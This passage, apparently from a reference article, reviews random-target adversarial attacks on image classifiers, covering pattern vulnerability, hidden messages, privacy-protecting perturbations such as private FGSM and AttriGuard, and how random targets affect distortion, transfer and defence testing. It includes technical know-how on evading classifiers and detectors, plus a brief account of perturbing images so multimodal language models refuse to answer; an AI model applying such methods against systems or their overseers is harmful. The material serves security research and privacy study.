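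This reading is a reconstruction, and the sum of absolute changes on a 0-to-1 scale could also reach 177.4. It is therefore reasonably safe to compare figures within one column of the table, but not between columns or between the CIFAR-10 figures and those from other studies. Even within a column, the exact percentage could change if the distance is not $L_2$.

The MNIST result also suggests that the optimisation was not quite exhaustive. The random attack's 1.99 is 13% above Carlini and Wagner's figure for random targets, while the ordinary untargeted attack's 1.40 is only 3% above their easiest case. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image with 10,000 steps for each, far more than the 500 steps used for the MNIST result. Part of the 42% increase may come from the shorter search, although a different sample of images and a separately trained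 network could also contribute.

### Did the attack remove the pattern?

Kwon and colleagues drew class maps for their own attack on both datasets and found that the wrong classes were evenly distributed for every source class. They concluded from this that the attack has no pattern vulnerability. The conclusion is very nearly right, but the maps are weak evidence for it.

If every attack reaches the class that was randomly drawn, the class map only records the draws. It will be even for any classifier, as long as the random number generator is fair, so the result that matters is the success rate. With 1,000 successes in 1,000 attacks, the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed about 0.3%, which is too low to help a defender noticeably. According to the theory, a defender who sees only the wrong label can then identify the true class 11.1% of the time, compared with 10% without the label.

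This reasoning depends on what counts as a success. The formal problem requires the classifier to output the randomly drawn class, but Kwon and colleagues also describe the aim as any label other than the true one. If they counted every wrong label, an attack that missed its target could still have produced one of the wrong classes most often confused with the true one, and we would need the maps to rule this out.

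A thousand images can show only roughly whether the draws are uniform. Spread over 90 pairs of source and output, they leave about 11 images per pair. Even with uniform draws, the most frequent pair would contain 19 or 20 images by chance, so a pair that occurred almost twice as often as it should could go unnoticed. A defender who used these counts to infer the true class from the wrong label, and tested the method on the same images, would appear to be right about 16% of the time even if the real figure were 11.1%.

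A more direct test would give a defender one set of attacked images to learn from, then ask it to infer the true classes of another set, once for the ordinary attack and once for the random one. Kwon and colleagues did not run such a test, so they did not measure how large the vulnerability was or how much removing it helped. Li and colleagues later came closest to this test with PRAC, whose accuracy on photographs of scenes fell almost to chance when a different attack chose its targets at random.

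### How the attacker must draw

All of the protection comes from drawing the target class at random, and several natural shortcuts weaken it. One is to draw a target for each source class once and reuse it. If the ten targets are all different, the attack becomes a fixed one-to-one map, and a defender who has seen enough examples can reverse it every time.

An attacker could also reduce distortion by drawing two different wrong classes and keeping the one that needs the smaller change, since the change needed varies so much between targets. With nine wrong classes, the nearest is among the two drawn in 2 out of 9 cases, so it becomes the output 22.2% of the time. If each label is the nearest wrong class for some source class, the defender's best retrieval accuracy is also 22.2%, twice the figure for a single draw.

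An attacker may also have reasons to exclude some classes. Someone who alters a picture of a tank gains little if the enemy's classifier reports an armoured vehicle. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and for each image the attacker excludes the true class and the three classes most similar to it, then draws evenly from the remaining six. If every label is still a possible target for some class, retrieval accuracy rises from 1/9 to 1/6, or 16.7%. Because the attacker excludes similar classes, the defender can infer that the true class is probably quite different from the false label.

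Drawing a new wrong label for each image also has a weakness when the defender sees several altered images and knows they show the same object. Each new label rules out one more class. With ten classes, three different labels leave seven candidates, and nine leave only the true class. If the labels are drawn uniformly, the defender needs about 25 images on average to see all nine wrong labels. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the same wrong label for every image of an object and drawing separately for different objects.

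### Hiding messages from people

Kwon and colleagues also propose using the attack for *steganography*, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file. The picture looks like a 7 to a person, but a network classifies it as a 2, which is the hidden message.

Thirty students and researchers from the Korea Military Academy and Kongju National University took part in the test, which used 100 original images and 100 attacked ones. Their first task was to name what each image showed. On MNIST, they recognised the attacked digits almost as well as the originals, with a difference of 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, they were right about 85% of the time for both kinds of image, and sometimes confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, or cars with trucks.

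In the second task, people had to name the hidden class. They did about as well as chance (11.1%) on CIFAR-10 and roughly 3 percentage points better on MNIST. Kwon and colleagues attribute the difference to the changes being slightly visible on the black-and-white digits. If the CIFAR-10 distances are on a scale of 0 to 255, a simpler explanation is that the average change to a photograph was about a twelfth of the change to a digit.

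According to the abstract, people were no more likely to find the hidden class than random selection would be, which fits the results for the photographs better than those for the digits. It is hard to judge whether the 3-point difference from chance on the digits is more than noise. If all 30 people judged 100 digits each, they gave 3,000 answers, and 3 points would be about five standard errors for independent answers. But the answers were not independent, because everyone saw the same images, and a few clumsy alterations could have produced the whole difference.

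The experiment tested whether people can see the alteration. It provides little evidence about pattern vulnerability, since the participants did not see the network's label and had no class map. It also did not include images from an ordinary untargeted attack, so it could not show whether the random target made the hidden class harder to find.

There is a good argument that it should. Someone looking for a hidden message sees the true class and has to guess the network's label, which is the reverse of the defender's task. In Zheng and colleagues' MNIST class map, someone who knows the pattern would guess correctly 45.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% with a uniform draw.

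However, a sender cannot communicate with a label drawn at random. To send a 2, the sender has to make the network output a 2, which takes an ordinary targeted attack. Kwon and colleagues concede that hiding information about a particular class may need a targeted attack. If the sender encrypts the message first, the target labels still look random to anyone without the key, and each image can carry up to $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits on a ten-class network.

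### Later uses

*Evasion Attack STeganography*, a later paper by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), uses targeted attacks to hide messages and watermarks in images. It encodes the data as the labels that the attacks produce. The attacks control several labels of the same image, so each image can hold more data than a single class would. The sender chooses all of these labels rather than leaving any to chance.

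Kwon later applied the term pattern vulnerability to a different clue. *Optimized Adversarial Example With Classification Score Pattern Vulnerability Removed* (Kwon, Ko and Kim, 2022) concerns the classifier's scores instead of its output class. Choosing the target class at random does not remove this clue, because an attack that minimises distortion tends to stop when the target's score is barely higher than the next-highest, and such a near tie looks suspicious whichever class was drawn.

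The 2018 papers had a modest reception. The repository of KAIST, the Korean institute where Kwon and Yoon worked, gives undated Web of Science citation counts of 19 for *Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network* and 5 for *Fooling a Neural Network in Military Environments*. Kwon and colleagues announced extensions to audio and video and a defence against their own attack. As of 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment in which a defender tries to recover the source class from this attack's labels. Random targets are common, but researchers mostly use them as Carlini and Wagner did, to measure how well an attack or defence performs.

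## Random targets for keeping photographs private

Online services run classifiers on the photographs people upload and can use the results to build advertising profiles. A user who does not want a service to know that a photograph shows a hospital can alter it before uploading it, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. The user is then the attacker, and the service tries to infer the source class.

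*Scene Privacy Protection* (Li, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2019) requires that people not notice such an alteration, that algorithms not detect it, and that it be *irreversible*, so that nobody can deduce the true class from the new label. The group's conference poster also counts it as a failure if the service can deduce the clean prediction. Some later work uses "reversible" in an unrelated sense. In *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026), it means that the original image can be restored exactly from the protected photograph, which is an advantage.

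### How private FGSM chooses a target

Li and colleagues found a problem with each existing rule. The usual form of N-FGSM needs the true class, so users would have to label every photograph themselves. L-FGSM always chooses the least likely class, a pattern that a service could learn. R-FGSM can randomly choose the true class when the model misclassifies the clean photograph.

Their own rule, *private FGSM* (P-FGSM), also draws at random but first sets the likeliest classes aside. It sorts the classifier's probabilities from highest to lowest, $p'_1 \ge p'_2 \ge \dots$, and keeps class $j$ as a candidate only if the classes ranked above it add up to more than a threshold $\sigma$:

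$$\sum_{i=1}^{j-1} p'_i > \sigma.$$

Take a made-up classifier with five classes and a photograph of a hospital room that it mistakes for a bedroom. With $\sigma = 0.8$, the rule gives:

| Class | Probability | Sum of the classes above it | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 0.50 | 0 | no |
| Hospital room (true class) | 0.35 | 0.50 | no |
| Nursing home | 0.10 | 0.85 | yes |
| Bar | 0.03 | 0.95 | yes |
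| Beach | 0.02 | 0.98 | yes |

Private FGSM picks one of the last three classes with equal probability. R-FGSM excludes only "bedroom", so one time in four it would target "hospital room" and correct the classifier's mistake. L-FGSM would always target "beach".

A higher threshold leaves fewer candidates. In the example, the nursing home is excluded at 0.9, and no class is left at 0.99. With 365 classes, a threshold of 0.99 always leaves at least one candidate, because the least likely class has a probability of at most 1/365, so the others add up to more than 0.99. When the classifier gives its first choice a probability above 0.99, private FGSM sets aside only that class and is identical to R-FGSM.

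The rest is an ordinary targeted attack, which stops once the target class reaches a probability of 0.99 or after 50 steps. In one example, the classifier recognised a church with 82.6% confidence before the attack and labelled it a "Zen garden" with 99.2% confidence afterwards.

### The test on private scenes

Li and colleagues tested the rule on 3,000 Places365 images, 50 from each of 60 classes that a user might want to hide, such as hospitals, bedrooms and places of worship. A target could be any of the 365 classes. They attacked ResNet-50, which labelled 56.40% of the clean images correctly and ranked the true class in its top five for 86.47%. For private FGSM they set $\sigma$ to 0.99.

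| Rule | True class is the top label | True class is in the top five | Most frequent single mapping | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 8.83% | 23.00% | 38% | 0.2298 |
| R-FGSM | 0.17% | 7.00% | 8% | 0.1414 |
| L-FGSM | 0.00% | 0.17% | 38% | 0.2805 |
| P-FGSM | 0.00% | 5.60% | 6% | 0.1416 |

The weakness in R-FGSM has a small effect here. ResNet-50 misclassifies 43.6% of the clean images, so the random draw should pick the true class for 0.12% of all images, or between three and four of the 3,000. The 0.17% in the table is five images, which is private FGSM's whole advantage in the top label. The problem would be more serious with fewer classes. With ten classes and the same accuracy, R-FGSM would target the true class for 4.8% of images.

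The advantage did not reappear when Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues compared the two rules again in 2020, using the same images and network but a fixed number of steps. R-FGSM misled ResNet-50 for 99.9% of images and private FGSM for 99.8%, and both kept the true class out of the top five for 97.0%. Some of these attacks may have run out of steps before reaching their targets, which would affect the results more than a rare unlucky draw of the target.

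### What the irreversibility measure can detect

The mapping column shows the largest share of one source class that ended in one target. L-FGSM sent 38% of aqueducts to "operating room", and N-FGSM sent 38% of bus interiors to "train interior". Each class has 50 images, so 38% is 19 images, far more than chance would produce. The 8% for R-FGSM is four images, and the 6% for private FGSM is three. If targets were drawn uniformly, at least one of the 60 source classes would almost certainly send three images to the same target, and there would be about a one in four chance that at least one class would send four. The difference between 8% and 6% is therefore not evidence that either rule spreads images more evenly across targets than the other.

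Li and colleagues' main measure of irreversibility is the Euclidean distance between the distribution of targets and a uniform one. If $f_j$ is the share of a source class's images that end in class $j$, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{365}\left(f_j - \frac{1}{365}\right)^2}.$$

They interpret a smaller distance as better protection. But 50 images can reach at most 50 of the 365 classes, so even a perfect draw scores well above zero. For $n$ images and $D$ equally likely classes, the expected squared distance is $(1 - 1/D)/n$, which gives a typical score of

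$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 1/365}{50}} \approx 0.141.$$

This floor is this report's own calculation, not a result from the paper. R-FGSM scored 0.1414 and private FGSM 0.1416. Chance alone would move an average over 60 source classes by about 0.0007, so the measure cannot distinguish either rule from a uniform draw, or one rule from the other.

The calculation assumes that the group measured the distance for each source class and then averaged the distances. Their definition is ambiguous and could also mean pooling all 3,000 images first. With pooling, the floor would be about 0.018, and both random rules would score nearly eight times that. Such high scores are hard to reconcile with their plots of the pooled targets, which they describe as close to uniform for both rules.

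With so few images, the measure would also miss a moderate bias. If a rule barred each source class from 58 particular targets and drew evenly from the other 307, the expected score would rise only from 0.141 to 0.143. Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues found that 307 was the median number of candidates when a target had to pass the 0.99 threshold on three classifiers at once. Such a restriction would reveal little in any case, since with 365 equally common source classes and every label still in use, the best retrieval accuracy would rise only from 0.27% to 0.33%.

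The scores for N-FGSM and L-FGSM are far above the floor, so their targets are concentrated. By this measure, L-FGSM should be easier to reverse than N-FGSM, but PRAC, the group's later lookup, recovered the clean prediction almost three times as often after N-FGSM. Concentrated targets can still be hard to trace back, as the theory section explained. For example, L-FGSM's most common target received 6.77% of all the images, about 203, and these must have come from at least five source classes.

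### Classifiers the user has not seen

A user seldom knows which classifier a service runs. Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues tested this case with DenseNet161, a more accurate network that none of the attacks had used. They also let the service filter each image by reducing the number of colour values, applying a median filter to smooth out isolated pixels, or compressing the image as a JPEG. To detect altered images, the service could compare the classifier's probabilities before and after filtering and flag differences above a threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered images.

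At each step, their new method, *robust private FGSM* (RP-FGSM), randomly picks one of several known classifiers and one of the filters, so that the changes do not depend too closely on any of them. The targeted version chooses its target as private FGSM does, while the untargeted version moves the image away from the clean prediction.

| Protection | Networks used to make it | DenseNet161 is wrong | Wrong after filtering | Detected |
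|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.6% | – | 5% |
| Private FGSM | ResNet-50 | 58.6% | 51.5% | 96.2% |
| RP-FGSM, random target | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, AlexNet | 86.5% | 79.4% | 55.9% |
| RP-FGSM, untargeted | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, AlexNet | 95.2% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

Private FGSM raised DenseNet161's error rate by only 17 percentage points over its rate on clean images. In one example, ResNet-50 classified an altered picture of a jacuzzi as a "garage" with almost complete certainty, but the other three networks still recognised the jacuzzi. The method also failed the second 2019 requirement, because the service could detect nearly every altered image. Filtering cut private FGSM's success rate from 99.8% to 63.2% even on the network under attack.

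RP-FGSM did much better, mostly because it used three networks. When it used ResNet-50 alone, its random-target version misled DenseNet161 only 62.8% of the time. Accounting for the filters while making the images also helped, since 85.7% of the images made with ResNet-50 alone still fooled that network after filtering.

The untargeted version has the best result in every column. It hides the true class from an unknown classifier more often, but its wrong labels may follow a pattern that could reveal the true class. Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues did not report an irreversibility score for either version, so the size of this risk is unknown.

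A random target also does not guarantee a random label on an unseen network. The random choice determines the label only if the new network also classifies the image as the target. Otherwise, the new network may assign the image to a class similar to the true one, as Ozbulak and colleagues observed for most transferred attacks on ImageNet. A researcher would need the class map of DenseNet161, which the group did not publish, to measure how much the label reveals about the true class.

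### AttriGuard

A year before private FGSM, *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) used randomly chosen false values to mislead a service that infers private facts, such as where a user lives, from public data such as app ratings. The software has no access to the true value or the service's classifier, so it trains its own classifier and relies on its changes to the public data fooling both.

AttriGuard works in two phases. For each possible value $i$, it first finds the smallest change $r_i$ to the ratings that makes its own classifier infer that value. It then draws one value at random and applies the matching change. Jia and Gong choose the probabilities $M_i$ to be as close as possible to a desired distribution $p_i$, while keeping the average number of changed ratings within a budget $\beta$. The solution is

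$$M_i = \frac{p_i}{\mu \lVert r_i \rVert_0 + \lambda}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1-\lambda}{\beta},$$

where $\lVert r_i \rVert_0$ is the number of changed ratings and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1 within the budget.

Suppose there are three cities. The classifier already infers the first, so that city requires no changes, while the second requires changing two ratings and the third requires changing six. A uniform draw would require 8/3 changes on average. With a budget of 2, the formula gives $\lambda = 0.75$ and probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. The budget makes cities that need fewer changes more likely, which brings back some of the pattern that the random draw was meant to remove.

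Unlike R-FGSM and private FGSM, AttriGuard may leave the data unchanged. If the classifier correctly predicts the user's city, the service in this example sees the true city 44% of the time. With no budget constraint and a uniform $p$, the method becomes the uniform draw over all classes from the theory section, which reveals nothing about the true class.

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on 16,238 users who had rated apps on Google Play, with 25 possible cities to infer. Without protection, a neural network inferred the right city for 39% of the test users and a random forest for 44%. Always guessing the most common city was right 10% of the time. AttriGuard reduced the accuracy of several classifiers to about that level by changing no more than four ratings per user on average. When the service and AttriGuard trained on entirely different users, the accuracy of the service's neural network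 stayed below 15%.

One experiment in the AttriGuard paper is close to a test of whether a service can infer the true city from the randomly drawn one. The service ran AttriGuard on users whose cities it knew and trained a network on the altered ratings, so the network could in principle have learned which false cities go with which true ones. It was hardly more accurate than a network trained on unaltered ratings. Removing noise by approximating the table of ratings with a few underlying factors worked better, but the accuracy of this method also approached the 10% level as the budget grew.

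A desired distribution that matched each city's share of users protected people better than a uniform one, especially with larger budgets. Jia and Gong explain that users in rare cities are then less likely to keep their true city. This explanation is incomplete, because users in common cities are more likely to keep theirs, and the uniform distribution would expose fewer people overall if every change worked perfectly and there were no limit on the budget.

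The experiments cover a single release of data. Jia and Gong acknowledge that a service that sees a user's ratings change over time could learn more.

### Does the protection last?

A user has to choose the alteration before uploading a photograph, but the service can try new classifiers and filters on it for years afterwards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey protective alterations of images in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* and find that researchers still test most of them against services that adapt little or not at all. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that routine processing can weaken the protection even when nobody is trying to remove it.

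Recent tests of this have mostly concerned image generation and editing. *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that cleaning the photographs defeated every existing defence against generating new pictures of a person. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, used only JPEG compression followed by halving the image size. They compared edits of protected portraits with edits of clean ones on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For DF-RAP, a method built to survive compression by social networks, these steps raised the score from 0.51 to 0.88, which means the protection was largely gone.

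These results are only indirect evidence about wrong labels, but they are consistent with the filtering results for private FGSM. A random target does not protect the photograph once the service has removed the alteration, because the classifier can then recognise the scene directly.

Some newer methods avoid giving a false class. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alters photographs so that a multimodal language model, which answers questions about images, refuses to discuss them. It draws the wording of each refusal at random from ten versions. A refusal is not one of the possible source classes described in the theory section, so it can work every time without revealing what the picture shows, but it makes the protection obvious.

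Six open models refused, on average, between 86% and 95% of questions about the images, depending on how well the user had anticipated the questions. The method required access to the models' parameters, and Shao and colleagues did not test it on closed models. Adding a little random noise to the images cut refusals to almost zero, although it lowered one model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 80%.

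A random false answer may also be less useful against models that reason about several clues at once. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) protect a photograph's location by choosing a false place that fits the climate, terrain and buildings shown, then editing small details to match it. Gemini-3-Flash then located 3.81% of images to within a kilometre, down from 25.71%, and GPT-5-mini located 2.48%, down from 16.95%. The protection weakened somewhat, but still held, when the model proposed several places or discarded conflicting clues. However, a plausible false place reveals something about the true one, because anyone who knows the method can assume that the two look similar.

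## What a random target costs, and what it does to tests of defences

An attacker who picks the wrong class at random gives up the option of choosing the nearest one. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, picking at random raised the mean distortion by 42% on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10. In other experiments, the increase has ranged from about a quarter to more than eightfold, depending on the distance measure and the dataset. The extra distortion can also make a weak defence look strong in tests, because a random-target attack can hit its distortion limit before reaching its target.

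### The extra distortion

Let $d_k$ be the length of the smallest change that puts an image into wrong class $k$. With $n$ classes, the best untargeted attack costs $\min_k d_k$, and the best random-target attack costs, on average,

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq y} d_k.$$

The average distance to the wrong classes is always at least the distance to the nearest one, and the two are equal only if every wrong class is equally far away. The extra distance a random target requires therefore depends on how unequal the distances are. If one wrong digit is at distance 1 and the other eight are at distance 2, a random target requires an average distance of 1.89, compared with 1 for an attack that can choose the nearest digit.

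This holds for the true minimum distortions, which real attacks may not find, so a well-optimised targeted attack can need less distortion than a weaker untargeted one. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool needed a mean $L_2$ distortion of 0.85 to reach any wrong class, while their own attack needed 0.33 to reach a random class and 0.51 to reach the hardest class.

The same experiments gave an early measurement of the gap. The table shows the attack's mean distortion when the target was the easiest wrong class, a random one or the hardest one.

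| Distance | Dataset | Easiest | Random | Hardest | Random ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 |
| $L_2$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| $L_2$ | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 |
| $L_\infty$ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| $L_\infty$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 |
| $L_\infty$ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
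| Changed pixels | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 1.9 |
| Changed pixels | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Changed pixels | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 8.5 |

The ImageNet rows are less exact than the others. Carlini and Wagner write that they approximated the easiest and hardest cases by trying 100 of the 1,000 classes, but they label these columns "untargeted" and "least likely" in their results table. If they did sample 100 classes, the easiest class was often outside the sample, and the real gap between the easiest and hardest cases is larger.

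The number of classes probably explains much of the rise from MNIST to ImageNet. A photograph of a sled dog has a few very close neighbours among the other breeds and hundreds of remote classes, such as airplanes and teapots, so the minimum comes from the close neighbours even though the average depends mostly on the remote classes.

Some class changes can be much harder than the average. The hardest on MNIST was probably from 7 to 6, which was also one of the few $L_2$ attacks that a person could see. In the class map that Zheng and colleagues measured, no attacked 7 became a 6. An attacker who picks targets uniformly at random would try that change on about one in nine 7s.

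### Does the gap shrink as images get larger?

Goradel, Pancino and colleagues argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) that choosing the wrong class should require relatively little extra perturbation when images are large. They rely on *concentration of measure*, which means that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional space tends to lie close to any region that is not too small.

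Scale every pixel value to between 0 and 1, so that an image with $n$ values is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. Take any region that fills at least half of the cube. The share of the cube farther than $\varepsilon$ from that region is at most

$$e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 4.3% at a distance of 1 and less than 0.001% at a distance of 2. The limit is the same for every $n$, although the cube's diagonal is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 111 for a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels and 693 for one of 400 × 400. A distance of 2 is therefore a smaller change per pixel value in a larger image.

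Shafahi and colleagues used this earlier for untargeted attacks. If the classifier assigns class $i$ to less than half of the cube, the other classes together fill more than half, and almost every point lies close to a point in one of them.

A single target class may fill much less than half. Suppose its region has volume $V_0$. Goradel and colleagues first enlarge the region by a distance

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}.$$

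When the original region is enlarged by slightly more than this distance, it must fill at least half the cube. Otherwise, the points outside the enlarged region would fill more than half, and the original region, lying farther than $\varepsilon_0$ from all of them, would be smaller than $V_0$. The half-cube result then applies to the enlarged region, so a targeted attack needs a distance of $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$, compared with $\varepsilon$ in the untargeted argument.

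The extra $\varepsilon_0$ doesn't depend on the size of the image. With ten regions of equal volume, it is 0.86. If the attacker can change pixel values by a typical 1%, a mean squared change of $\gamma = 0.0001$, the allowed distance is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{n\gamma}$, which is 1.1 at 64 × 64 and 6.9 at 400 × 400. Adding 0.86 increases this distance by 77% for the smaller image and 12% for the larger. As $n$ grows with $\gamma$ fixed, the relative increase goes to zero.

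The theorem has two assumptions. Every class must keep at least the volume $V_0$ however large the images become, and the probability density of each class must have a limit $U_i$. An image from class $i$ then has a targeted adversarial example within the stated distance, or already has the target label, with probability at least

$$1 - U_i e^{-\pi n \gamma}.$$

Goradel and colleagues found that the density assumption fails on real images. They enclosed the images of each class in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For a set of vegetable-seed photographs, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. A density confined to such a box must reach at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the guarantee is vacuous unless $\pi\gamma$ exceeds $\lambda$. Even at 32 × 32 pixels, this would take a mean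 squared change above 0.25, whereas real attacks need about 0.0001 or less.

The box volumes are rough estimates. The method needs more images than each image has pixel values, so Goradel and colleagues turned each photograph into dozens by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing it. This still left far too few images for the guarantee to hold.

The result also weakens their defence of the volume assumption. They reason that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair share of the cube. But if real images occupy almost none of the cube, a classifier can label all of them correctly and still divide the remaining volume very unevenly. Finally, the theorem compares upper limits on the two distortions. The true untargeted distortion may be far below its limit, in which case the ratio of the true distortions need not approach 1.

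### The measured gap at four resolutions

With the theory inconclusive, the experiments carry more weight. Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that resolution changed while the subjects stayed the same. They used three collections:

- VegSeed: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30: 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB: 17,411 AI-generated images, where the task is to say which of ten generators made each one.

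They trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four ways of training or defending them, four resolutions and three collections. For each collection and resolution, they picked the network that best resisted untargeted attacks and attacked it with a version of PGD that takes small steps and stops as soon as it succeeds. The next table gives the mean squared change at which targeted attacks succeeded 90% of the time, divided by the same figure for untargeted attacks.

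| Collection | Target class | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

These are ratios of squared changes, so their square roots are comparable to Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ figures. On Food-30, the average target needed 1.9 times the untargeted distance at 64 pixels and 1.6 times at 400. The gap is modest and smaller at 400 pixels, but still far from zero.

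ResynthDB doesn't follow the trend. Goradel and colleagues suggest that its changes at high resolution are too small to give stable ratios. Another possible cause is that the most resistant network varied with image size. It was MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, EfficientNet at 256, and at 400 a classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. VegSeed also switches networks after 64 pixels. Food-30 uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 throughout, so it gives the cleanest comparison of the three. But the researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attack and fixed it for the targeted one, which could account for part of the gap even on Food-30.

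The conclusion also depends on the choice of measure. Converted to Euclidean distance, the untargeted threshold on Food-30 rises from 2.0 at 64 pixels to 5.2 at 400, and the targeted one from 3.7 to 8.5. The difference between them grows from 1.7 to 3.2, whereas under the theorem it would be constant. The distances rise even though each pixel changes less in the larger image, because there are 39 times as many pixel values to change.

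Carlini and Wagner's threefold gap on ImageNet, with images of 299 × 299 pixels, is larger than any of these average gaps. ImageNet has a thousand classes, while Goradel and colleagues' datasets have at most 30. Higher resolution may well narrow the gap, but so many classes seem to widen it, and the theorem assumes that the number of classes does not grow.

### Images made on one network and shown to another

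All these figures assume that the attacker can compute gradients on the network under attack. Choosing the class adds much more difficulty when the attacker has to work on a substitute network.

Kurakin and colleagues saw an early sign of this with two copies of Inception v3 that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. They made adversarial images using one copy, kept those that fooled it and tested them on the other. FGSM images fooled the second copy 56% to 58% of the time, and images from an iterative attack that moved away from the true class fooled it 41% to 46% of the time. Iterative images aimed at the least likely class fooled it only 13% to 15% of the time, even though any wrong label counted. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks fit too closely to one network's parameters.

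In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two goals on 500 ImageNet-style photographs that every network labelled correctly before the attack. They made the adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on three networks of other designs. Every attack in the table except PGD was designed specifically to transfer between networks.

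| Attack | Any wrong label, limit 16/255 | Target label, limit 16/255 | Any wrong label, limit 4/255 | Target label, limit 4/255 | Target label on ResNet-50 itself, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 0.6% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 1.6% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 61.8% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 100.0% |

PGD almost always reached its target on the ResNet-50 but never on the other networks. BFA is a less fair example, because it reached the target only 27% of the time on the network it had full access to. It is designed to disrupt features of the true class, which helps little in producing features of a particular wrong class.

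Part of the difference comes from what counts as success. Wang and colleagues point out that a large change can degrade an image until many networks make mistakes, without exploiting a weakness that the networks share. Requiring a specified target rules out most of these accidental successes, so Wang and colleagues recommend it as one of several stricter tests of whether an attack really transfers. They don't recommend combining a target with the 4/255 limit as a main test, because nearly every attack then scores zero.

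*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports a larger comparison across 13 networks and defences, including the network used to make the images. BFA's average success rate was 71.6% when any wrong label counted, but 4.3% when the attack had to produce a target label. ILPD, which also disturbs a network's internal features, fell from 63.3% to 1.6%. MBA, which attacks many slightly different versions of the substitute network, fell much less, from 74.1% to 40.5%.

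Methods designed for targeted attacks do better. The Everywhere attack, which works on many local regions of the image at once, averaged 41.3%. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which introduced the method, reports an average success of 49.7% with random targets, and 36.1% with the hardest targets and a ResNet-50 as the substitute.

Against a network trained to resist attacks, most targeted methods in the larger comparison scored close to zero, including the Everywhere attack at 0.2%. Untargeted methods mostly scored 40% to 50% against that network, but strong and weak ones scored so similarly that much of their score may come from the network's ordinary errors.

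Targeted attacks can transfer well between networks. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the attacker describes the target class in words and uses CLIP to compute a single pattern that pushes any image towards that class. With this pattern, ImageNet networks that the attacker had never queried predicted the chosen class up to 85% of the time. The pattern exploits concepts that many networks share rather than the decision boundaries of one substitute network. An attacker who prepared such a pattern for every class could pick one at random for each image.

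With most other methods, the real network rarely gives the image its target label, so the wrong label may again be one of the usual confusions that help a defender infer the true class.

### Why a random target flatters a defence

Researchers usually test a defence by fixing the largest permitted change to an image and counting the images that the network still labels correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if it reaches any wrong class within that limit, whereas an attack with one random target has to reach that particular class.

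Suppose a defended classifier has 1,000 classes, and an attacker can make it assign each image to any of ten wrong ones. A perfect untargeted attack succeeds on every image, while a perfect attack with random targets succeeds on about 10 in 999, or 1%. A test with random targets would make the defence look almost unbreakable, although it protects none of the images from misclassification.

The tests differ most for defences that work to some extent. On Carlini and Wagner's undefended ImageNet network, a random target needed a mean $L_\infty$ change of only 0.006, about a tenth of the common limit of 16/255, so a good attack at that limit succeeds whichever class it draws. A defence that moves the decision boundaries further from the input may put the remote classes beyond the limit while the nearest class is still well within it.

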